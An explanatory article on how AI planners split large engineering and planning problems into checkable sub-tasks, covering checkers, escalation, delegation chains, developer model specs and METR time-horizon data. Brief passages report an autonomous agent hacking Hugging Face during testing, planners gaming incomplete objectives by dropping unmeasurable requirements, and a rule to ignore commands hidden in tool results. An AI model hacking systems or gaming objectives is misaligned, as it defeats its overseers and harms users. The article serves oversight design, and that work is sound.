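# Splitting large planning problems into checkable sub-tasks for AI models and people

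## How a planner splits, routes and checks a problem

Task decomposition means dividing a large problem into smaller ones that separate workers can solve, then combining their solutions. Engineers and project managers have long worked this way. Since about 2023, large language models (the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) have also done the dividing. A model breaks a goal into pieces, sends them to other models, ordinary programs or people, and combines the results. A model that acts through tools in this way over many steps is usually called an *agent*.

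The *planner* is the model that splits the problem and later assembles the results. Each piece is a *sub-task* with its own inputs, output and *success criterion*, the stated condition the output must meet before anything else may rely on it. A *checker* tests the output against the criterion. It can be a simulation, a test suite, a proof tool, a second language model or a person measuring with a ruler.

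### Two problems too large to judge whole

Suppose a manufacturer wants to redesign the aluminium housing of an electric motor. (This case and the next are invented.) The current housing weighs two kilograms. The new one should weigh a fifth less, carry the same load, shed the same amount of heat and be made on machines the factory already owns. Nobody can tell whether the design meets all these requirements just by looking at the finished drawing. Thinner walls save weight, but they increase the stress in the metal and change how heat escapes. Ribs restore strength but may be impossible to machine. Each requirement needs a different test, and often a different expert, and passing one test is little evidence that the design will pass the others.

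The other case is a national grid operator that wants a ten-year expansion plan. Suppose it has 40 candidate projects (new lines, substations, battery sites) and may build each in any one of ten years or never. That gives 11⁴⁰ possible plans, more than 10⁴¹, not counting choices of route or size. Even a single plan is hard to judge, because its quality depends on demand forecasts, power flows after a failure, construction dates and finance. It also depends on who should have to live beside a pylon, which simulation can't determine.

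### The cycle, step by step

The work begins with a written goal and its limits, which should stay fixed while everything else changes. A harness is the program that surrounds a model, passes it instructions and runs its tools. The harness that Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* stores the user's original request apart from the plan, so the request remains the reference for completion even if the planner revises the plan. They did this because a worker can finish its step and still miss the goal. For example, a database query may return the right rows with the wrong column types.

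Next the planner splits the problem into sub-tasks. For the housing, these might cover the outer shape, the load cases, the walls and ribs, the cooling fins and the machining sequence. For the grid, they might be regional demand forecasts, candidate routes, power-flow studies and a construction schedule. Some requests are better left whole. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) scores every request from 0 to 10 before any work starts, based on its length, its number of requirements, the range of subjects and tools it involves and the depth of reasoning it needs. By default, only requests that score 7 or more are considered for splitting. One way to decide how far to split is *contract-first decomposition*, a principle in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). The planner may delegate a piece only if someone can check its outcome, and otherwise splits it further.

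The planner then sets criteria that can be tested. "Peak stress below 120 megapascals in every load case" is a usable criterion because a simulation can check it, whereas "strong enough" is too vague. A typical criterion for the grid is that no line carries more than its rated power after any one other line fails. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) warns that validating a computed temperature field for peak temperature does not validate it for the location of the hot spot or the number of cycles the part will survive. The housing therefore needs a separate criterion and separate evidence for each of these.

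A *sound checker* never accepts an output that violates the criterion as written. A correct program that adds up the masses of the parts and compares the total with the limit is sound, but a language model that reads the drawing and gives its opinion is not, even if its opinion is usually right. A wrong output that passes its check is a *false acceptance*. Soundness helps only with what the criterion covers. For example, a housing can pass checks for mass and stress and still leave no room for a spanner to reach the bolts.

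The planner also has to record which sub-tasks depend on others. A *dependency graph* shows this with a dot for each sub-task and an arrow from each one to those that need its output. It can't contain loops, because the sub-tasks in a loop would wait for one another forever. The *interface* is what one sub-task must deliver to another, such as bolt positions and wall thickness for the housing, or hourly megawatts per region for the grid. A very simple program can catch a broken interface. In *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question-answering systems on company material, every task lists the files it must produce, and a scheduler checks, without using a language model, that whatever a later task requires is on an earlier task's list.

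*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dependency, where one sub-task supplies something another needs, from a coupling, where two sub-tasks affect each other by changing a shared resource. Arrows can't show couplings, which have no direction and set no order of work. A *coupling constraint* is a limit that several sub-tasks share. Suppose the northern and southern grid teams each count on 30 new transformers, but the suppliers can deliver only 40 in total. Each regional plan is feasible by itself, but the two together need 60 transformers.

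*Routing* means choosing which model, tool or person does a sub-task. Power-flow calculations go to a *specialist*, a program or model for one kind of work, while a first cost estimate may go to a cheap general model. Other sub-tasks, such as choosing between two valleys for a high-voltage line, go to an *overseer*, a person who decides, reviews or signs off and is answerable for the result.

*From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs agents like the staff of a company, with a single human at the top. A sub-task becomes ready only when the system has resolved everything it depends on, which normally requires a reviewer to accept the work. When a worker reports that it has finished, the system marks its sub-task "completed", but any sub-tasks that depend on it stay blocked until it is resolved. Workers may also know very little about the rest of the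 job. In the proof-writing system of *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a sub-agent (a separate session that the planner starts for one task) can't see the planner's conversation. It works from the instructions, notes and files it receives, so anything missing from them will also be missing from its work.

When an output fails its check, trying again takes the least work. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), an experiment on value-added tax cases, an ordinary program sends out the sub-tasks in dependency order, validates each result and repeats a failed sub-task up to a fixed number of times. If it still fails, the program marks the case as failed and keeps the trace for analysis. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes retrying first, then repairing the plan locally, and only then writing a new plan.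 This order should keep a model from replanning repeatedly without progress, though Wei reports no experiments. Yu and colleagues set a default limit of three rounds of review, after which the sub-task goes to a higher supervisor.

*Escalation* passes a sub-task to an overseer, because a check failed or because the matter needs human judgement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for it:

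escalate if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here p is the estimated chance of success, τ is the lowest acceptable chance, and B is the most the agent may spend without asking. Under this rule, signing the contract for an undersea cable would go to a person, however confident the model was. The least reliable term is p, because a model that is wrong about the work may also misjudge its chance of success.

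People remain responsible for more than emergencies. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a deployment of coding agents in which people chose what the product was for, approved a specific version of the plan and an exact revision of the tests, and decided whether the consequences in live use were acceptable. They also handled cases where the evidence could not show whether a requirement was unclear or something had failed. The audit did not measure how much of their time this took.

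Last, the planner combines the accepted outputs, and a checker tests the whole against the original goal. According to *LongWoF-Bench* (2026), a test set of long workflows, this test is needed because locally reasonable decisions can add up to an invalid result when one of them breaks an interface, an ordering or a boundary condition. A late change can also invalidate a result that has already passed. For example, if the fins pass with walls three millimetres thick and the strength sub-task later trims the walls to 2.5 millimetres, the fins' temperature result no longer holds, even though the fins themselves haven't changed. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, prescribes a local repair and recheck for a local defect. When a prerequisite changes, it has the agent follow the recorded dependencies, revise the plan and verify the affected results again, including those that had already passed.

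### One sub-task as a record

In software, all this becomes a set of records. *SPIN* (2026), a planning method for industrial tasks, describes each sub-task in four numbered fields. The table applies this notation to the walls of the motor housing and adds a criterion, which has no field of its own in *SPIN*.

| Part of the record | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | the number 4 in each field name | 4 |
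| Description | `#Task4` | Choose wall thickness and rib layout |
| Prerequisites | `#Dependency4` | 1 (outer shape), 2 (load cases) |
| Expected output | `#ExpectedOutput4` | Geometry file, wall thickness in mm, mass in grams |
| Criterion | added here | Mass at most 1,600 g; peak stress below 120 MPa in every load case from 2; no wall under 2.5 mm |
| Assignee | `#Agent4` | Structural-simulation agent |

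Other systems record different fields for each sub-task. Chen and colleagues write a sub-task as ⟨g, i, o, a⟩: objective, inputs, outputs, and the shared resources it may read or change. The last entry lets a program detect coupling between sub-tasks. Yu and colleagues store a description, an assignee, a status, a result and a running cost, and have a reviewer judge the result. Wei gives every sub-task an "output contract". Giving the criterion its own field seems better, because otherwise the checker has to infer the standard from the description, and two checkers may infer different standards.

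### Planning, execution and checking

Planning, executing and evaluating are easy to confuse, partly because one model can do all three in a single session. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them in a vocabulary for agents built from 565 descriptions of behaviour in published papers. Planning means working out what to do next, including how to divide the task. Executing means only carrying it out. Evaluating means judging quality or correctness, against a known answer or against goals, constraints and rules. The vocabulary also lists deciding, the moment of commitment, as a separate activity.

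The harness of Joshi and colleagues puts the same separation into three lines, here in simplified form:

Gₜ = P(C, Sₜ)
Sₜ₊₁ = Exec(Gₜ, Sₜ)
dₜ = V(C, Sₜ₊₁)

C is the original objective, S is the record of work so far, G is the current graph of sub-tasks, and t is the round number. The planner P makes a graph from the objective and the record, and executing that graph adds to the record. The reviewer V then compares the updated record with the objective and makes a decision d to submit, continue or stop. V does not use G, because a reviewer that only confirmed that every planned step had happened would miss anything the plan left out.

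Some systems use instructions to keep planning separate from execution. The prompt in *ROMA* (2026) tells the planner "Do not execute; only plan" and allows it to return only sub-tasks and their dependencies. *SPIN* adds a test between planning and execution. A validator checks that the four fields line up, that the numbering has no gaps, that each dependency points to an earlier step and that each named agent is on the permitted list. If the plan fails, the planner receives the errors and repairs it. A plan that passes can run, but these checks don't show whether the housing will be strong enough.

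### What checking costs

This arrangement helps most when checking an answer takes much less work than producing one. Exam timetables are the standard example. With 200 exams and 20 time slots, there are 20²⁰⁰ ways to assign them, or about 10²⁶⁰. To check a finished timetable for clashes, a program compares at most 19,900 pairs of exams, looking for two in the same slot that share a student. Clever search is far faster than trying every assignment, but no known method finds a valid timetable quickly in every case. Parts of the grid plan are also harder to solve than to check. Fitting 40 projects into ten annual budgets may take a long search, but checking the result only requires adding up the project costs for each year.

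How much easier an answer is to check than to find depends on the question, though. Checking that a plan stays within budget is quick. Confirming that it is the cheapest plan that works may be as hard as finding it, since the checker must rule out every cheaper plan unless the solver supplies a proof with the answer. Fatigue life can take months of physical testing, even for a part that took a day to draw, and a demand forecast for year nine can't be compared with actual demand until then. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points to subjective tasks, where people can disagree even when they have a precise scoring guide, and to errors that surface long after someone has marked the task complete.

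The timetable's gap between solving time and checking time may not carry over to other sub-tasks. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026), a study of how to schedule work among unreliable workers, assumes that verifying an output takes negligible time compared with executing the task. It calls lightweight verification the most critical issue, and describes it as possible for certain problems and still a subject of research. A planner therefore has to establish the gap for each kind of sub-task.

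Checking can also add a lot of expense and time. On 53 clinical conversations, Joshi and colleagues compared direct answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 with answers from their harness, which used the same model for most of the work. The harness raised the mean cost per task from $0.29 to $2.13 and the mean time from 0.59 to 6.80 minutes. These increases include planning and execution, so review accounted for at most this much. A check can also break the thing it tests if it acts on it. In a separate episode, on a virtual machine, an extra round of verification disrupted a working environment.

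### Where the method came from

The idea is older than language models. In the mid-1970s Earl Sacerdoti's program NOAH began with a coarse plan and expanded each step into finer ones, and Austin Tate's NONLIN followed soon after. Their descendants, hierarchical task networks, have come back into use. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a language model looks at each sub-task once its prerequisites are complete and either sends it for execution or divides it again. Reid Smith's Contract Net protocol of 1980 assigned tasks through bidding. A manager program announces a task, contractors bid, the manager picks a winner, and the winner does the work and reports back. In *COALESCE* (2025), Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues note that the protocol creates heavy message traffic in large systems and handles failures crudely, and that bids from language models are harder to assess because their skills are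 often qualitative and their results vary. HuggingGPT, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2023, combined splitting with assignment. ChatGPT divided a request into tasks, chose a specialist model for each from the Hugging Face library by reading the models' descriptions, and wrote up the results.

HuggingGPT chose among models that already existed, but by 2026 a planner could also set up its own workers. The main agent in *AOrchestra* (2026) has two actions, delegate and finish. To delegate, it specifies a new sub-agent's instructions (including success criteria), background material, tools and underlying model. Commercial systems have moved the same way, and Joshi and colleagues describe OpenAI's Sol Ultra as a multi-agent system. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the text of a tool that a model uses to launch a sub-agent, with settings for the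 new agent's first task, model and reasoning effort. According to that text, the model should delegate sub-tasks that are easy enough for a sub-agent and can run in parallel with its own work, and keep whatever is too difficult to hand over well or too tightly coupled to the rest.

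## Rules for dividing and assigning work

With an instruction like that, the model has to judge which sub-tasks are easy enough to hand over. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026 by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes rules for the same decision. The rules cover delegation from people to AI agents, between agents, and from agents to people. They are supported by argument and comparisons with human organisations, not by experiments.

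In this framework, delegating a task means assigning the work, granting the authority to do it, and establishing who answers for the outcome. A planner that tells a purchasing agent to "find a foundry" has only split off a piece of work. To delegate it, the planner must also decide how much the agent may spend and who is responsible if the foundry is a bad choice.

### What decides who gets a sub-task

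The framework describes a task by eleven attributes, including its complexity, duration and cost. Six of them most directly affect who should do the work and how closely someone should watch it.

*Criticality* is how much harm a failure would do, and *uncertainty* is how unclear the inputs, the surroundings or the chance of success are. The planner can set fixed checkpoints in advance if conditions are stable; otherwise, people have to be available to step in when something unexpected happens.

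*Verifiability* is how hard and expensive it is to check the result. If a proof tool or test suite can check the work, the planner can give it to a worker it has no reason to trust. Open-ended research is very hard to check, so it needs either a trusted worker or a lot of expensive human attention. With a better checker, the planner can therefore use a cheaper worker, but the checker protects only against faults it can detect.

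Work is *reversible* if someone can undo its effects. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it is not. If reversible work fails, the planner can automatically pass it to another worker, but a failure in critical, irreversible work must stop the job or go to a person. Wei's order of retrying first and replanning last is therefore safe only for reversible work.

*Subjectivity* is how much success depends on preference. Designing a compelling logo requires a person to say what they want, usually over several rounds, whereas an objective task can have a pass-or-fail contract. *Context* is how much background the worker needs and how sensitive that background is. An outside agent can look up the density of an alloy without learning anything about the company, but it can't plan a price negotiation without seeing the company's costs.

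The framework gives no numerical thresholds for any of these, and they can conflict within one job. For example, a supplier's quote is easy to check, but an order based on it may be impossible to cancel. It makes sense to split the job between the two steps, so that an agent collects the quotes and a person places the order.

### Splitting until someone can check the result

Contract-first decomposition works as a recursive procedure, meaning that it applies itself again to every piece it produces. In simplified form:

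1. Take a piece of work and look for an available checker that can test its outcome precisely and at acceptable cost.
2. If there is one, write the contract and assign the piece.
3. If there isn't, because the outcome is too subjective, too expensive or too complex to verify, split the piece and go back to step 1 with each part.

The planner has to know which checkers are available before it starts splitting the work. Suppose a factory has a program that simulates heat flow but none that simulates vibration. "Check the motor's thermal behaviour" can then be a sub-task without further splitting, while "check its vibration" needs to be split further, or perhaps needs a laboratory test.

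A job can usually be split in more than one way, so in the framework the planner drafts several proposals, matches each to the available workers, and obtains estimates of its chance of success, cost and duration. In an example with invented figures, one proposal for a cast metal part might give the shape and the mould to separate specialists, who expect to finish in four days with a 70 per cent chance of success. Another might give both to one specialist, who needs six days but has a 90 per cent chance because the shape and the mould strongly affect each other. The planner chooses one proposal and keeps the others in case circumstances change. The final specification must also state each worker's role, resource limits, reporting frequency and required proof of competence.

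All this takes effort, and for a small enough task the effort exceeds the value of the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls the size below which this happens the *complexity floor*. Tasks of low criticality, high certainty and short duration can skip the whole procedure, and the planner just does them. The paper gives no formula, but a simple version would be to delegate only if

s + (w + v) / p < d

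Here s is the cost of writing the specification and finding a worker, w is the worker's cost per attempt, v is the cost of each check, p is the chance that an attempt passes, and d is what it would cost the planner to do the task itself. If p is 0.8, the planner needs 1.25 attempts on average. With s at $0.10, w at $0.20 and v at $0.05, delegation costs about $0.41, so a planner that could do the task to the same standard for $0.40 should keep it. If the worker costs only $0.10 per attempt, delegation costs about $0.29 and is the cheaper option. The formula leaves out delay and the cost of a false acceptance, which for a critical task may be far larger than all the costs the formula includes.

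### A pump housing, from machined to die-cast

Suppose a company machines the aluminium housing of a small coolant pump from solid metal. It wants to switch to die casting, in which a press forces molten aluminium into a steel mould. Each casting costs less, but the mould is expensive and hard to alter. Trapped gas and shrinkage can also leave pores, which weaken the metal and may let the coolant leak. The company makes 40,000 pumps a year, and the coolant reaches 6 bar.

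The table shows how a planner might divide the work. **All figures are illustrative, not engineering guidance.** *Draft* is the slight taper that lets a casting slide out of its mould, and a *gate* is an opening where the metal enters.

| Sub-task | Criterion | Checker | Assignee | Escalate when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load requirements | Pressure, temperature and bolt loads for all 6 operating states, each with a source | Script for completeness; pump engineer for the values | General model with access to test records | A state has no record, or two records differ by more than 10% |
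| Geometry | Mass at most 850 g; walls 2.5–4 mm thick; draft at least 1.5° | Rule-checking script in the design software | Design agent | No shape meets all three limits, or the motor flange has to change |
| Fatigue simulation | No crack predicted in 10 million pressure cycles at twice the expected stress | Second simulation program, with peak stress agreeing within 5% | Structural-simulation agent | The programs disagree, or no fatigue data exist for the cast alloy |
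| Mould filling | Mould full within 60 milliseconds; porosity below 1% by volume near sealing faces | Casting simulation, with a script reading its output | Casting specialist | Three gate positions have failed |
| Supplier quote | Three written quotes, at least one within €7.50 per housing and €90,000 for the mould | Script for the figures; buyer for authenticity | Purchasing agent | Fewer than three foundries reply; always before an order |
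| Line layout | 20 finished housings an hour over an 8-hour shift, within 120 m² | Simulation of the production line | Factory-planning agent | An emergency exit or a fixed machine would have to move |
| Safety sign-off | Five sample castings hold 18 bar for 60 seconds without leaking; no open item on the hazard list | Test rig with a calibrated gauge; second engineer for the hazard list | Safety engineer, as overseer | Any leak, or any departure from the approved drawing |

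The checkers in the table aren't equally strong. The script that checks the mass can be sound, but agreement between two fatigue programs is weaker evidence because both may be using data for solid metal that doesn't apply to a porous casting, so missing fatigue data is a reason to escalate even when the programs agree. The assembled pump also needs its own check, since small permitted deviations in separate parts can add up to a bad fit.

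The company must also pay for the mould before anyone can make the five sample castings for the safety test, so whoever approves the €90,000 will have simulations and quotes but no pressure test of a real casting. The company could pay for a cheaper trial mould first or accept the risk. The planner can estimate the cost of both options, but a person should choose between them, because the company can't get the money back once the foundry has cut the steel.

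The table leaves out one thing the company asked for, which was to "make it easy to service". As worded, this fails the contract-first rule, because no available checker can test it. The planner therefore splits it:

- **A mechanic can reach every bolt.** The design software checks for 30 mm of clear space around each one.
- **The job needs only standard tools.** A script compares the tools listed in the procedure with those in the company's service kit.
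- **Changing the seal is quick.** This is still too vague, so the planner splits it again:
  - The written procedure has at most eight steps, which a script can count.
  - Five mechanics each change the seal on a prototype in under 15 minutes, which a supervisor can time.
  - The housing has the right compromise between easy servicing, price and the risk of leaks.

The last item can't usefully be split any further. Suppose a removable cover would cut the seal change to six minutes, but would add €0.60 to the cost of each housing and create another joint that could leak. Agents can work out that the cover costs €24,000 a year and estimate how often the new joint would fail. The service manager has to decide whether saving nine minutes of a mechanic's time is worth that money and that risk. A person also had to choose the 15-minute limit, so even the part that a stopwatch can check involved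 some human judgement.

### When splitting does not reach a check

The servicing example split neatly because most of the request was about things someone could measure. Other problems may not split as well. One example is whether a pump will last twenty years. Splitting this into questions about the seal, the bearing and the housing produces three questions that still take twenty years to answer directly, plus a new one about how the parts wear together. Under the rule, the planner keeps splitting until each part can be checked, which may never happen.

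The complexity floor limits how many pieces a planner can usefully create. If a job contains 100 hours of work and no piece shorter than half an hour is worth delegating, the limit is 200 pieces. But a piece that is long enough to delegate may still have no checker.

A planner can also make sub-tasks checkable by dropping the requirements it can't measure. For example, it could replace "easy to service" with "a mechanic can reach every bolt" and consider the request met once that check passes. The framework discusses a similar problem in AI training, where a system scores well on an incomplete objective while defeating its purpose. Contract-first decomposition could make this problem more likely, because a planner that is allowed to delegate only checkable work has a reason to prefer requirements that are easy to check.

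*Intelligent AI Delegation* offers two partial answers. One is to mark some sub-tasks for people, either because agents aren't reliable enough or because the field requires human judgement. Highly subjective work goes to someone who states what is wanted and gives feedback over several rounds. This ends the recursion but weakens the rule. The service manager's decision about the cover, for example, can't be checked precisely, so the planner relies on a person who is answerable for it.

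The other answer is a procedure for disputed results. The worker puts down a deposit before starting. The result is accepted unless the delegator challenges it within an agreed period and puts down a matching deposit. If no automatic method settles the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error found after this period still lowers the worker's reputation score.

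Disputes can deal with poor work that somebody notices, but they can't restore a requirement the planner dropped, because no worker agreed to meet it. As a simple safeguard, the planner can record at every split what the pieces leave out and assign that remainder to a named person. The contract-first rule doesn't include this step, which kept the question of the cover from being lost in the servicing example. The step can't be used for everything, because people who receive too many such questions start approving them without much thought.

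### Long chains of delegation

A worker may divide its sub-task and delegate the parts. Suppose the pump company's owner wants a cheaper housing that is just as reliable. The planner tells the purchasing agent to get the price below €7.50. The purchasing agent tells a sourcing agent to remove optional services from the foundry's quote, and the sourcing agent removes the leak test on each casting. Each agent followed an instruction that looked harmless, and the quote now passes its check, but the owner is about to buy 40,000 housings a year that the foundry has not tested for leaks.

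*Intelligent AI Delegation* explains such cases with the *zone of indifference*, a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a worker carries out without thinking critically about them. For today's models, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule. As the delegation chain gets longer, small departures from the original intent pass unquestioned from one agent to the next.

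The proposed remedy is *dynamic cognitive friction*. An agent should recognise when a permitted request is too ambiguous in context to carry out without questioning the delegator or asking a person to verify it. Routine, low-stakes work should go straight through, because people who have to approve every step get used to the requests and stop reading them. Uncertain or unexpected cases should require a justification or a person's decision.

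It isn't clear how well current models could do this. The paper notes that they may be reluctant to challenge a request, because they tend to please whoever gives the instructions, and that they are often overconfident. An agent also needs to know the purpose of the work. The sourcing agent can't object that removing the leak test defeats the purpose if nobody has told it that reliability matters. Each contract therefore needs to state the purpose, although this means sharing more of the company's information with every worker.

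The framework also assigns responsibility along the chain of delegation. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, B must check C's work and include signed statements about it when delivering to A. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's properly. This spares A from inspecting every worker, but a signature only shows who vouched for the result, so B's signed report can still be wrong if B used a poor test.

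The framework adds a *liability firebreak* at certain points in the chain, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. In the pump example, the purchasing agent would have to guarantee the owner against leaking housings or ask the owner before removing the test. Since software can't pay compensation, the company that runs the agent, or an insurer, would have to provide the guarantee.

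Permissions should shrink as work moves down the chain. The sourcing agent, for instance, needs to read the foundry's quote but not the company's bank details. Narrow permissions limit the damage a compromised agent can do, but they don't prevent someone from splitting a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. An agent that screens only its own sub-task may have no way to notice the larger aim.

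### What developers ask of models that direct others

Some of the same rules appear in the documents AI developers publish to describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level instructions, those of the developer who built the application, and those of the user. Default guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) gives weight to instructions from Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Anthropic relies more on judgement than on a strict ranking, and prefers firm rules mainly where errors would be severe or where people could exploit their absence.

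Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, tool results have no authority by default. If a sub-agent's report reaches the planner as a tool result, the planner can use its information but should not obey any instructions in it. For example, if the purchasing agent returns three quotes and the sentence "approve the mould order today", the planner should compare the quotes and ignore the instruction, unless someone with authority has told it to accept such instructions. This protects against a supplier who hides commands in a document. The quotes still need a separate check for accuracy.

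OpenAI also required the model and the user to agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which sets out the sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause. Every scope has a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new one. The model may not start sub-agents without explicit authorisation. If it delegates, all workers below it must keep to the same scope and obey any later order to stop. The DeepMind framework is stricter on this point, since it would give each worker only the permissions required for its own sub-task.

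Under the 2025 text, a model should seek approval if it can't finish the task within the agreed scope, or if a wider scope would give a much better result. If an instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, the user may have made a mistake, or the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should also check before taking any costly action. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. But OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything.

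Anthropic's constitution for its general-access models gives "broadly safe" behaviour the highest priority. This includes not undermining people with the proper authority when they tell a model to stop an action, even if the model is confident that it is right. Anthropic distinguishes this from blind obedience. The company notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a planner that combines several kinds of model shouldn't assume that they all follow the same rules.

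OpenAI has since revised its document. In August it added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits (*Model Release Notes*, 2026), and a larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi compared the October version with the previous text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. A new passage bars models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or taking it indirectly, which closes an obvious loophole for a planner with sub-agents. Another new section covers supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown.

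Another change loosened the rule on controlling side effects, which used to be fixed and is now a user-level principle that a user can explicitly override. thezvi regretted the change, but also reported an assessment by Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no functional difference given what users could already do. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new text is also clearer about authorisation and trade-offs between goals.

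The documents and the DeepMind framework agree more about questioning instructions than the documents' rankings might suggest. The 2025 *Model Spec* compares the model to a conscientious employee who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that the company does not want models to pursue it autonomously. A sourcing agent that followed these principles could point out that dropping the leak test conflicts with the owner's wish for reliability, but it should not secretly put the test back.

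These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and neither company claims that its models always do so. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI as saying that current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 text. The update came after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during testing. A company that uses a planner therefore has good reason to enforce the most important limits outside the model. The 2025 *Model Spec* suggests recording each scope in fixed fields, including the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce them. The program that runs the pump company's purchasing agent could then block a €90,000 order even if the agent judged it a good idea.

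## How errors accumulate and how checks contain them

A spending limit that stops unauthorised orders won't stop an agent from getting a wall thickness wrong. In a long plan, rare mistakes add up even if every worker is good. If each step is right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps all succeed about once in 23,000 tries. For a 90 per cent chance that all 100 steps are right, each step has to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

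The formula assumes that any wrong step spoils the result. Many plans can succeed despite some errors, since a cost estimate that is 2 per cent off may change nothing, and a later step sometimes exposes an earlier mistake. But the formula shows why a worker that looks excellent on separate test questions can be useless for a long job.

### Success falls as tasks get longer

METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a task models can handle before errors make them fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the *50 per cent time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rates. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which that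 curve crosses 80 per cent.

If a model made errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. Measured 80 per cent horizons are also much shorter than 50 per cent horizons. Earlier in 2026, the most advanced model had an 80 per cent horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, while the leading 50 per cent horizons were several hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains METR's latest measurements. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven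 months since 2019.

These values are uncertain, especially for the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remaining tasks could show where it would fail. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added longer tasks.

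Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29 per cent of tasks that had no valid timings.

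Someone planning a factory should worry more about what METR's tasks leave out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and few require making good use of a scarce resource. A plan divided among several agents with one budget has all the features these tasks mostly lack. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than one would predict by extrapolating METR's chart.

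METR also excludes work that splits easily. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so the horizon describes work that one agent does in one piece. Cutting a 40-hour job into 40 one-hour pieces creates 40 places to put a check, but if the model makes errors at a constant rate, the split alone does not make it more likely to finish the job. For example, if the model has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the whole job, it has a 98.3 per cent chance of completing each piece, and still a 50 per cent chance of completing all 40.

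### What an imperfect checker can do

Suppose a worker's attempt at a sub-task is correct with probability p. The checker rejects correct outputs at rate r and accepts incorrect ones at rate a. The worker tries again whenever the checker rejects an output.

Take p = 0.8, r = 0.05 and a = 0.1. Out of 1,000 attempts, 800 are right, and the checker accepts 760 of those. The other 200 are wrong, and it accepts 20. So 760 of the 780 accepted outputs are right, or 97.4 per cent. In general, the chance that an accepted output is right is

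p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

Retrying doesn't change this figure, because each new attempt has the same odds as the last. The table applies the figure to a plan with 40 sub-tasks, each with p = 0.8, where one false acceptance spoils the plan.

| Checker | r | a | Accepted output is right | All 40 are right | Attempts needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the planner keeps every first attempt | 0 | 1 | 80% | 0.013% | 40 |
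| Lets through 1 wrong output in 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 97.4% | 35% | 51 |
| Lets through 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 99.7% | 90% | 52 |
| Lets through 1 in 100, but rejects half the right outputs | 0.5 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 82% | 100 |
| Sound | 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 53 |

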